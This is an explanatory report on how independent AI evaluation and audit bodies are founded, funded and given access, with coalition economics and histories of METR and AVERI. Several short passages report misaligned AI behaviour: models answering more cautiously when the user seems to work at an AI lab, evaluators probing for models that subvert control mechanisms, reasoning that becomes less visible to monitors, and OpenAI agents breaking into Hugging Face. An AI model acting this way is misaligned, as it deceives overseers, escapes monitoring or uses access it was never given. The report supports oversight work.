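# How third-party AI evaluation and audit bodies are founded, and who initiates them

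## What third-party AI bodies do and what their founders need

Third-party AI bodies test AI systems, audit the companies that build those systems, or write the standards for both. They are neither the builders nor the builders' customers. Other industries have had similar bodies for generations, such as accountants who audit company books and laboratories that test electrical goods before shops sell them. The practice is young in AI, and most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

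These companies have promised more outside checking by the end of 2026 than the existing bodies can easily supply. Six signatories of a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

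### Four different jobs

Companies and journalists use "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably, which hides four rather different jobs.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluator usually gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure capability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a current example, in which six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. They want to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

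Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalise evaluation results beyond the test settings. Models may also respond differently depending on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

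An audit checks a company's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. It examines the company as much as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue for this wider scope in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) because a model can do harm without being released to the public, and because much of the risk depends on how a developer protects its systems and makes decisions. (They use "evaluation" more broadly than most, to mean any measurement of models or the organisations that run them.) Probably the closest example at a frontier developer is the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Outside assessors who work within a developer and have access to its internal systems and people are called embedded evaluators. Accenture's work will be an audit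 in the strict sense only if its staff measure Anthropic against criteria and reach a conclusion.

A standards body writes the criteria that evaluators and auditors apply. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1, which lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. Its effect is clearest in a disclosure, covered by NPR, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but it allows readers of the disclosure to see how short the test was.

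Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since she runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Accreditors exist for ordinary corporate AI. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. For frontier safety, however, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an auditor accreditation programme in January 2026. They also called for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

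### Who does the checking

A developer runs a first-party check on itself, and publishes the results of many such checks in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank testing a model before buying it. A third-party check is done by someone who neither makes nor buys the product.

The developer can see everything, but it also wants to release the product. The bank has good reason to be strict, but it sees only what the seller shows it and tests only for its own purposes. A smaller customer may not have the expertise to test anything. The third party has no product to sell and can publish one result for everybody, but it often lacks adequate access to the system. Brundage and colleagues base their whole proposal on this problem. They argue that companies' statements draw on inside knowledge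 but carry little credibility, and that credible outsiders have too little access.

"Third party" describes an organisation's position and guarantees little about its independence. Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either firm's press release. Goodfire, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI took on in November 2026, will publish its findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is useful, but it is still close to first-party work.

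### The five things a founder must secure

The founders of a third-party AI evaluation or audit body need demand for its results, money, access to the systems it assesses, criteria to judge them by, and staff who can do the work.

Demand means that somebody wants the result and will act on it, most obviously users, policymakers, investors or insurers. Insurers may have the most direct reason, since some now exclude AI harms from their policies, and audits could give them data for setting a price. So far, though, outside checks have depended mostly on developers' willingness, reinforced by political pressure. OpenAI, for example, said that its November programme also supports its commitments under the accord. Law would be a more reliable source of demand. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators to large developers but does not require them. Australia's government announced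 on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models, although Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft bill, starting date or threshold for which companies would be covered. In the meantime, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

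Developers are the easiest source of money for an evaluation or audit body, but taking their money does the most to damage its credibility. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and it has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. A fee that covers the payroll would presumably create a stronger incentive. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose every financial tie, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgently look for other ways of being paid.

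A third-party body's access to an AI company limits what it can find out. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

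OpenAI's November programme drew most criticism over the access it gives assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

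An auditor's access also limits what readers can conclude from the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the top level, the auditor has checked enough directly to rule out any significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

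An evaluator needs criteria to turn findings into a verdict. It can report that a model did something alarming in 6 per cent of trials, but nobody can say whether the company passed unless someone has stated beforehand what counts as acceptable. No agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, and OpenAI said when defending its programme that none exists for embedded evaluations either. A new body can write its own criteria, but it then has to persuade others to accept them, and a developer has an incentive to prefer criteria it already meets.

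Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because an auditor cannot check work that nobody on the team understands. Most people with that knowledge gained it at or near the developers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that competent assessors have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Embedding auditors at the developer may make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called desks inside the developer "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's report. Embedding, which best solves the problem of access, therefore also puts the most strain on impartiality. Waiting periods for people who move between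 developers and auditors would help somewhat, but would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

A body's independence depends on where its founder gets the five things listed above. A body whose money, criteria and staff all come from the developers can start quickly, but sceptics have little reason to believe what it publishes.

Suppose a retired security engineer founds a body called Plumbline. A foundation gives it $6 million for two years, and a frontier developer lets it interview engineers and test models a month before release. Plumbline publishes clear criteria and hires fifteen good people. In its first report, it finds that the developer's monitoring misses a third of the dangerous actions in a trial. The developer thanks Plumbline and releases the model on schedule, because no law, insurer or customer makes the release depend on the report. For the next model, the developer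 gives Plumbline only a week, and nobody outside complains. When the grant runs out, the foundation asks which decisions the reports have changed. Plumbline cannot name one, and its engineers take jobs at developers. Plumbline had money, access, criteria and staff, but it failed because nobody needed its findings.

### Ten bodies compared

Some of the bodies below began inside another organisation or under another name. The last column lists the type of funding each one started with, which may since have changed.

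| Body | Founded | Initiator | Main job | Main source of money at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft | Guidance on responsible practice | Member companies |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies and academics behind MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software | Benchmarks, at first for speed and later also for safety | Membership fees |
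| METR | 2022, within the Alignment Research Center | Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI | Evaluating models | Donations |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues | Evaluating models | Philanthropic grants |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Shared safety practices and research | Member companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | UK government | Evaluating models | Public budget |
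| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | US Department of Commerce | Evaluating models and writing guidance | Public budget |
| AI Underwriting Company | 2025 (public launch) | Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, and co-founders | A standard, audits and insurance for AI agents | Venture capital |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | 2026 (public launch) | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Research and standards for auditing frontier developers | Donations |
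| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Proposal | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards and accreditation of auditors, possibly testing | Membership terms undecided in September 2026 |

The authority in the last row is a plan. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

None of the nine existing bodies mainly accredits frontier auditors. Bodies started by individuals or governments have tested unreleased frontier models, while groups of companies have mostly kept to guidance, research and benchmarks, where one member seldom has to judge another. The planners of the proposed authority, however, want it to accredit auditors and were still debating in September whether it should run tests itself, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Rival companies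 would then be paying for a body with some power over their own releases.

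## Why a few rivals would start a shared body and others would stay out

A developer that pays for a shared body also helps its competitors. If outside audits calm the public or persuade a legislature to write a lighter law, every developer benefits, including those that paid nothing and admitted no auditors. Economists call this free riding, and it may prevent a body from being founded even when it would leave the whole industry better off.

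Companies with a common interest may not act on it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, pointed out that each member of a group weighs the cost of acting against only its own share of the gain. Suppose a shared testing body would cost 2.5 and bring the industry 10. A company that expects more than a quarter of that gain will found the body alone if it has to. If ten equal companies each expect a tenth, each would gain only 1, so none will found it alone.

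Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to fund it alone. "Latent" groups are so large that nobody notices whether one member contributes, and they get nothing done without coercion or a reward that only contributors receive. In an "intermediate" group, no member would fund the good alone, but everyone notices when somebody stops contributing. Olson thought that theory could not predict whether an intermediate group would obtain the good, only that it would need some coordination to do so.

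Frontier AI developers probably form an intermediate group, because there are only a handful of them and each would know which of the others had joined. Somebody still has to pay for talks, bargaining and the first staff before the body has produced anything, and Olson counted this cost of organising separately from the cost of the good itself. A group already organised for another purpose has met part of this cost, so the Frontier Model Forum, where several developers already work together, may make a further body easier to start.

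### The smallest group that gains

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One player told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear one and nobody would mind. Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who would be better off changing their behaviour together, even if everyone else carried on as before. For companies, k is the minimum viable coalition, the smallest group that would benefit from founding a body even if no others joined.

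A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this works. Six identical developers could join an audit body. Joining lowers a developer's own payoff by c, through fees, staff time and the discomfort of disclosure. It also adds b to the payoff of every developer, member or not, because accidents become a little rarer and the public a little less hostile. Let b be 1 and c be 2.5. Since b is smaller than c, nobody joins alone. With k members, each member gets kb − c and each outsider gets kb.

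| Members (k) | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – |

Three developers are enough to start the body. Each founder gets 0.5, while each of the three outsiders gets 3 without contributing. A founder still wouldn't gain by leaving, because the two remaining members would each lose 0.5 if they continued. They would disband, and the founder that left would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and already gets 3 as an outsider.

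In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) applied the same arithmetic to treaties between countries. No court can force a country to sign a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning the parties keep to it because it suits them. In his model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b. In the example, c/b is 2.5, so the stable number is three.

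A stable coalition can fail to achieve most of the possible gain. In the example, three members produce a total of 10.5 for the industry, while six would produce 21. Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), worked through a harsher case in which ten identical countries share a polluted resource and each chooses how much to clean up. The coalition again stops at three members, because a fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The agreement raises the ten countries' total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

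All six developers in the example would also rather be outsiders than founders. Barrett notes that if countries decide one after another, the early ones decline and the last few sign because they can no longer leave the job to others. A developer can therefore gain by refusing early and convincingly, and the rest may lose time waiting for each other.

Founders can reduce this risk by signing an agreement that takes effect only when enough others have signed, as treaties often do. Unlike states, companies can also sign a contract that, as Barrett points out, courts can enforce as long as the cooperation is legal. A contract could bind the three founders, but it could not make a fourth developer sign.

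The outsiders might still join as a group. If the first three founders are firmly committed, the other three developers can get 3.5 each by joining together, rather than the 3 they get outside. All three would have to join, because two would get only 2.5 each. Schelling concluded from this kind of case that a first coalition can be too large. If four developers had founded the body, the other two would get 4 each by staying out and only 3.5 by joining together.

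### What changes the size of the coalition

Olson called member-only benefits, such as cheaper insurance or access to public contracts, "selective incentives". Let s be the value of such a benefit to each member. The fourth developer gets 4b − c + s if it joins and 3b if it stays out, so it joins once s reaches c − b, which is 1.5. A benefit of 1.5 removes the free-riding problem because this threshold is the same however many developers have already joined. The fifth and sixth would join at the same value, and even a single member would break even.

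A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If s is only 0.6, two members get 0.1 each and can keep the body going by themselves. The third founder can then leave without ending the body, which raises its own payoff from 1.1 to 2. The benefit makes the body easier to start but cuts its stable membership from three to two. Founders who want broad membership should probably look for one substantial benefit, such as access to government contracts, before working on minor ones.

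The benefit of joining may also grow as membership increases. An insurer learns more from six audited developers than from two, and buyers come to recognise a mark they see often. A few early members could therefore make joining worthwhile for everyone else, an effect called tipping. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) studies tipping in risk-management investments and calls the smallest group that can start it the "minimum critical coalition".

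The group needed to bring in the rest of the industry can be larger than a minimum viable coalition. Suppose that s is 0.4 times the number of members. Two members can now sustain the body, with a payoff of 0.3 each, but a third would still rather stay out. Once there are three members, a fourth gets 3.1 by joining and 3 by staying out, and the fifth and sixth gain even more by joining. Three founders would therefore bring in the whole industry, provided they stay until the fourth joins. Until then, each of them could raise its payoff from 1.7 to 2 by leaving.

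Members may also lose business to competitors because they hold back releases while auditors finish their work. If each member loses business worth 1, its total cost rises to 3.5, and three members would now lose 0.5 each. The smallest viable group becomes four, whose members get 0.5 each while the two outsiders get 4 each.

The burden on members would depend on who stays outside. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share its cost, however many others use the light. Whalers who limit their own catch gain nothing if enough others keep whaling without limit. Olson made a similar point about markets, where each firm's sales come at its rivals' expense. If firms hold back output together, a single holdout may capture most of the benefit, so it can demand a lot in return for cooperating.

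If a few developers set up a body to write test methods, outsiders can use those methods without much reducing their value to the members. If the body delays releases, however, outsiders can sell to the customers who would have waited. It would therefore be easier for a few developers to sustain the standards work that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned than a joint rule against releasing models that fail a test. Such a rule would work only if its members were well ahead of all other developers, or if customers and governments turned away from developers that ignored it.

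### What the model leaves out

The frontier developer with the largest business has the most to lose if the public turns against AI, so it may start a body that a group of equally large developers would not. It may then have to pay most of the costs, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. It can threaten to stop paying unless smaller members contribute, but the threat is weak because it would suffer most if the body closed. Olson suggested that this helps to explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The imbalance is a further problem for an audit body, because auditors have the most reason to avoid upsetting the member that pays most of the budget.

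The model also treats founding as a single decision, whereas real developers deal with each other year after year and so might be able to punish free riders. For example, they could agree to cooperate until one of them cheats, and never again after that. If they care enough about the future, this threat can in theory keep any number of them cooperating.

Barrett doubts that anyone would believe such a threat, because the companies would know in advance that they would all be better off forgiving a cheat and resuming cooperation. He therefore allows only punishments that the others would want to carry out after someone cheated. In his model, the others stop cooperating until the cheat has made amends by doing its part alone for a while. The more companies there are, the more they give up by stopping, and beyond a certain number they would rather forgive. With b at 1 and c at 2.5, full cooperation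 holds in an industry of at most three companies, the same limit as when companies decide only once.

Barrett's result is about cooperation by everyone, so it does not rule out a lasting body that only some developers join. He also notes that countries have found stronger punishments by linking one issue to another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Developers could similarly reserve valuable services for members, although competition law may limit this.

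Real agreements are often larger than simple models like this one predict. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, international environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average, and more than three quarters have over five. The model is therefore a poor guide to exactly how many companies would join a body, but it is more useful for working out what would make another company join or leave.

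A large membership also does not prove that a body achieves much. The model assumes that members who incur c do something that helps the industry, but founders can set up a body for show. If membership requires only a signature and an annual meeting, c is so low that even a little good publicity makes joining worthwhile, and every developer may sign. The FAO report similarly concludes that a treaty with a great many members is unlikely to require much more of them than they would have done anyway.

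Outsiders can check whether a body has at some point made a member fix something it would have left alone, or has failed or expelled one, as a serious body will have done. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists features that effective programmes tend to share: pressure on members to comply from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial compliance checks (often by a third party), and a place for members to negotiate new rules as circumstances change. A body set up for show could easily provide a place to negotiate rules, but it would have more trouble imitating impartial checks, because they might produce an embarrassing result.

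### Three reasons to pay

Developers may want a shared body because the public judges them together. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers and politicians are unlikely to check which rivals had better safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, but a law passed in response would presumably apply to its competitors as well. King, Lenox and Barnett call this a reputation commons, by analogy with a shared pasture that any one herder can ruin. Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that wanting to protect such a commons can lead firms to set up a self-regulatory body. They found that in the American chemical industry, one firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry had set up such a body.

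A shared reputation raises b, because each member's good behaviour is worth more to everybody. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, two developers can found the body and gain 0.5 each, but outsiders get 3 each, so they still have no reason to join. Barrett found the same pattern in treaties, where stable coalitions tend to be smallest when cooperation would do the most good. A frightening accident might therefore lead quickly to a new body, but one with few members. Every developer would want to take part regardless of the others only if b rose above c.

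A second motive is to forestall regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies may restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for stricter rules is no longer worthwhile. As with reputation, the benefit reaches every developer the law would have covered, whether or not it joined. But the benefit may be all or nothing, because legislators will probably go ahead with their bill if they see half the industry outside a voluntary body.

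Suppose that avoiding the law is worth 4 to each developer, and that legislators will hold off only if at least four of the six join. If membership costs 2.5, four members get 1.5 each. The group is stable because if any member left, the law would pass and apply to that developer too. The other two developers stay out and get 4 each. This motive can produce a larger coalition than a shared reputation does, but it gives members little reason to make the body stricter than legislators demand. It also works only if developers believe they would otherwise face a law.

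A developer may also want to prove its quality to buyers. A bank or a hospital cannot easily see how carefully a model was tested, so a mark from a trusted auditor may win the developer a contract. The mark is informative only if a careless developer would struggle to get it. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), describe voluntary programmes as clubs whose members do more than the law requires and in return share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. That reputation loses its value if members can keep it without doing the extra work.

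If membership signals quality, it gives developers a benefit they can't get by staying out, so it can bring in some that would otherwise free ride. But the wish to signal quality can also make founders oppose growth. Olson remarked that if an exclusive social club of 400 became a club of 4,000, the old members would lose what the new ones gained. Similarly, a safety mark stops helping a developer stand out once every competitor has it. Founders who want to stand out may be tempted to set criteria that suit them better than their rivals.

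### How to tell the motives apart

A body's founding date is weak evidence of its founders' motives, because a serious accident damages the industry's reputation, prompts new bills and makes buyers nervous within a few weeks. The founders' statements are only slightly better evidence, since "we want to raise standards across the industry" is compatible with all three motives. Most founders probably have a mixture of the three. Their choices about members, publication and the law are more informative.

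Founders worried about a shared reputation should want the least careful developer to join, because it is the most likely to cause the next accident. They might offer it a reduced fee or help it meet the criteria. Founders who want to impress buyers should keep that developer out until it qualifies. If the purpose is to prevent a law, founders should recruit the companies whose absence legislators would notice most, which may be the largest rather than the most dangerous.

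The founders' motive also affects what the body publishes. A mark for buyers needs results for each named company. Members protecting a common reputation may prefer to correct each other in private, because a published failure at one company could hurt them all. Private correction can be sincere and may make members more candid, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Founders trying to satisfy legislators gain most from announcing how many companies have joined and what those companies have promised.

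The best test of why a founder joined is probably how it responds to a proposed law requiring every developer to take part. Such a law would end free riding, so a founder that cares about the industry's reputation would probably welcome it. A founder that wants membership to set it apart from rivals has less reason to, because they would all have to join too. A founder that joined to avoid regulation is likely to oppose the law, or at least ask that its own body take the law's place. If the bill then fails, that founder would probably lose interest, which might show in the body's budget and in how much access its members allow.

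## Founders who come from inside AI companies

A single founder can avoid the free-riding problem, because a nonprofit can open with one determined person and one grant, without rival developers agreeing on who pays. METR, AVERI and the AI Underwriting Company all had founders who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. These founders had to want to change an industry that had trained and paid them.

### Why insiders try to change their industry

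Sociologists use "institution" for any established practice that people take for granted, such as AI developers checking their own models. People who work within an institution learn from it what is normal and what is worth wanting, which makes it hard to explain why any of them would try to replace it. Sociologists call this problem the paradox of embedded agency.

DiMaggio (1988) argued in *Interest and Agency in Institutional Theory* that new institutions arise when organised actors with enough resources see a chance to realise interests they value highly. He called such actors "institutional entrepreneurs". His account identifies what a founder needs, but it doesn't explain why one employee sees such a chance when colleagues don't.

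In *Institutional Entrepreneurship in Mature Fields*, Greenwood and Suddaby (2006) offered an explanation for why the five largest accounting firms, which were at the centre of their industry, tried to combine accountants, lawyers and consultants in a single business. This broke with how the professions had organised themselves. Earlier theory expected change to start at the edge of an industry, among organisations that gain little from the existing order. In their account, the firms had seen alternatives while working for clients in many industries, and had outgrown the professional bodies that were supposed to restrain them.

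Frontier developers are in a similar position to the accounting firms. No professional body has authority over the developers, and their staff can see how other fields check dangerous work because they deal with universities, security firms and governments. But the accounting firms wanted a change that would bring them more business, whereas Barnes and Brundage wanted more outside scrutiny of companies like their former employer. The study therefore applies better to the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning than to Barnes or Brundage.

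Battilana, Leca and Boxenbaum (2009) reviewed this research in *How Actors Change Institutions* and found that change is more likely when a field is in trouble, for example after a crisis, and when the would-be founder's position lets them see alternatives and get resources. The founder then has to describe the problem in a way that wins allies. The review also includes people who did not at first intend to change an institution, and people whose attempts failed. Including the failures is sensible because a study of only successful founders would make insiders look more effective than they are.

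### How METR began

Beth Barnes began evaluating AI models while working at OpenAI. According to her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, she checked code-writing models there before release for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their makers did not intend. She left in the summer of 2022 and joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had founded. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she recalled talking with Christiano about what a good developer ought to do, and the work gradually became an organisation.

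OpenAI then approached the project about testing GPT-4 before its release, as part of a general programme for outside testers. Anthropic also gave the project early access to Claude. Barnes's past presumably made these companies more comfortable, although she did not claim it got her the invitations. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed the companies' permission to publish. It stated in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

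Barnes's inside knowledge probably mattered more for policy than for getting access to models. From late 2022, she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what developers should promise to do if tests found dangerous abilities. This work led to "responsible scaling policies", in which a company says at what point it would stop building more capable models unless it had certain safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents.

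The team first considered a common standard prescribing particular safeguards, but found that the companies differed too much. Google, for example, already had specialist teams and isolated machines to protect Gmail data, while OpenAI would have had to build something similar from scratch. A rule for everyone would have been either very complicated or needlessly strict, so the team let each company set its own limits and hoped that outside pressure would tighten them. Someone who knew the companies less well might have written a tougher standard that none of them adopted, but under this compromise developers wrote the criteria for judging themselves.

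The project announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became a separate nonprofit called METR that December, according to METR's list of updates. It received large donations from late 2024 onward. Formal access took longer than independence. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had piloted "informal" evaluations with several companies but did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

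### How AVERI began

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy and advised the company on preparing for AI with human-like general abilities. He resigned in October 2024, and his AGI Readiness team ended with his departure, The Next Web reports. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by August of that year, according to Fortune (2024).

AVERI launched publicly on 15 January 2026. Brundage said he founded it because he had learned at OpenAI that companies were making up their own norms and that nobody forced them to work with outside experts (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI is a think tank and carries out no audits itself, so he did not need a developer's invitation to start it.

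Brundage's years in the field had also given him a network. He launched AVERI alongside the proposal for frontier auditing and its assurance levels, which he had written with colleagues at 27 other institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Apollo Research, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. This allowed a new organisation with a handful of staff to present its plan as the work of a wide group of experts.

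By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn lists its funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The AI Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in AVERI's success. Brundage said the company donated because it sees the value of audits in checking compliance with the standards it writes.

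No frontier developer is on the list, but AVERI accepts gifts from people who work or used to work at one, provided they are not executives. Brundage described these donors as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. METR refuses such gifts. AVERI's approach is defensible, since paying for outside scrutiny of an employer hardly favours that employer. But many such employees hold company shares, so some of AVERI's potential funding depends on how well the developers do.

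AVERI still needs others to carry out its recommendations. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* objected that AVERI's plan leaves open who will do the audits and on what basis, and called for funding that does not come from the companies being audited. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups to do the audits.

### Staff who stay

An employee who leaves an AI developer to found a watchdog loses access to the developer's internal discussions. Employees who stay can still follow what the company is doing and argue with its leaders, but they depend on it for their salaries.

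In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a later letter in which Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, and two colleagues said that she had coined the term "pacing". Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

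Wang described the letter as a request to the US government, so it was not an attempt to found a new body. It gave staff at competing companies a common demand and a name for it. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed pacing, and Altman made his promise of wider access for outside evaluators. The letter's contribution is hard to judge because two other events came between it and these statements. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that drew politicians' attention.

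### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a report by Wall Street Journal journalists in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led up to this. On 1 September, The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators told Balesni they suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor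 for the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. According to Balesni, the company said he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She also says she reported the matter within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

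All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. Korbak and Balesni suspect a motive other than the one they were told. They had been pressing OpenAI and other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could still monitor it.

OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. OpenAI has not said publicly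 what information anyone mishandled.

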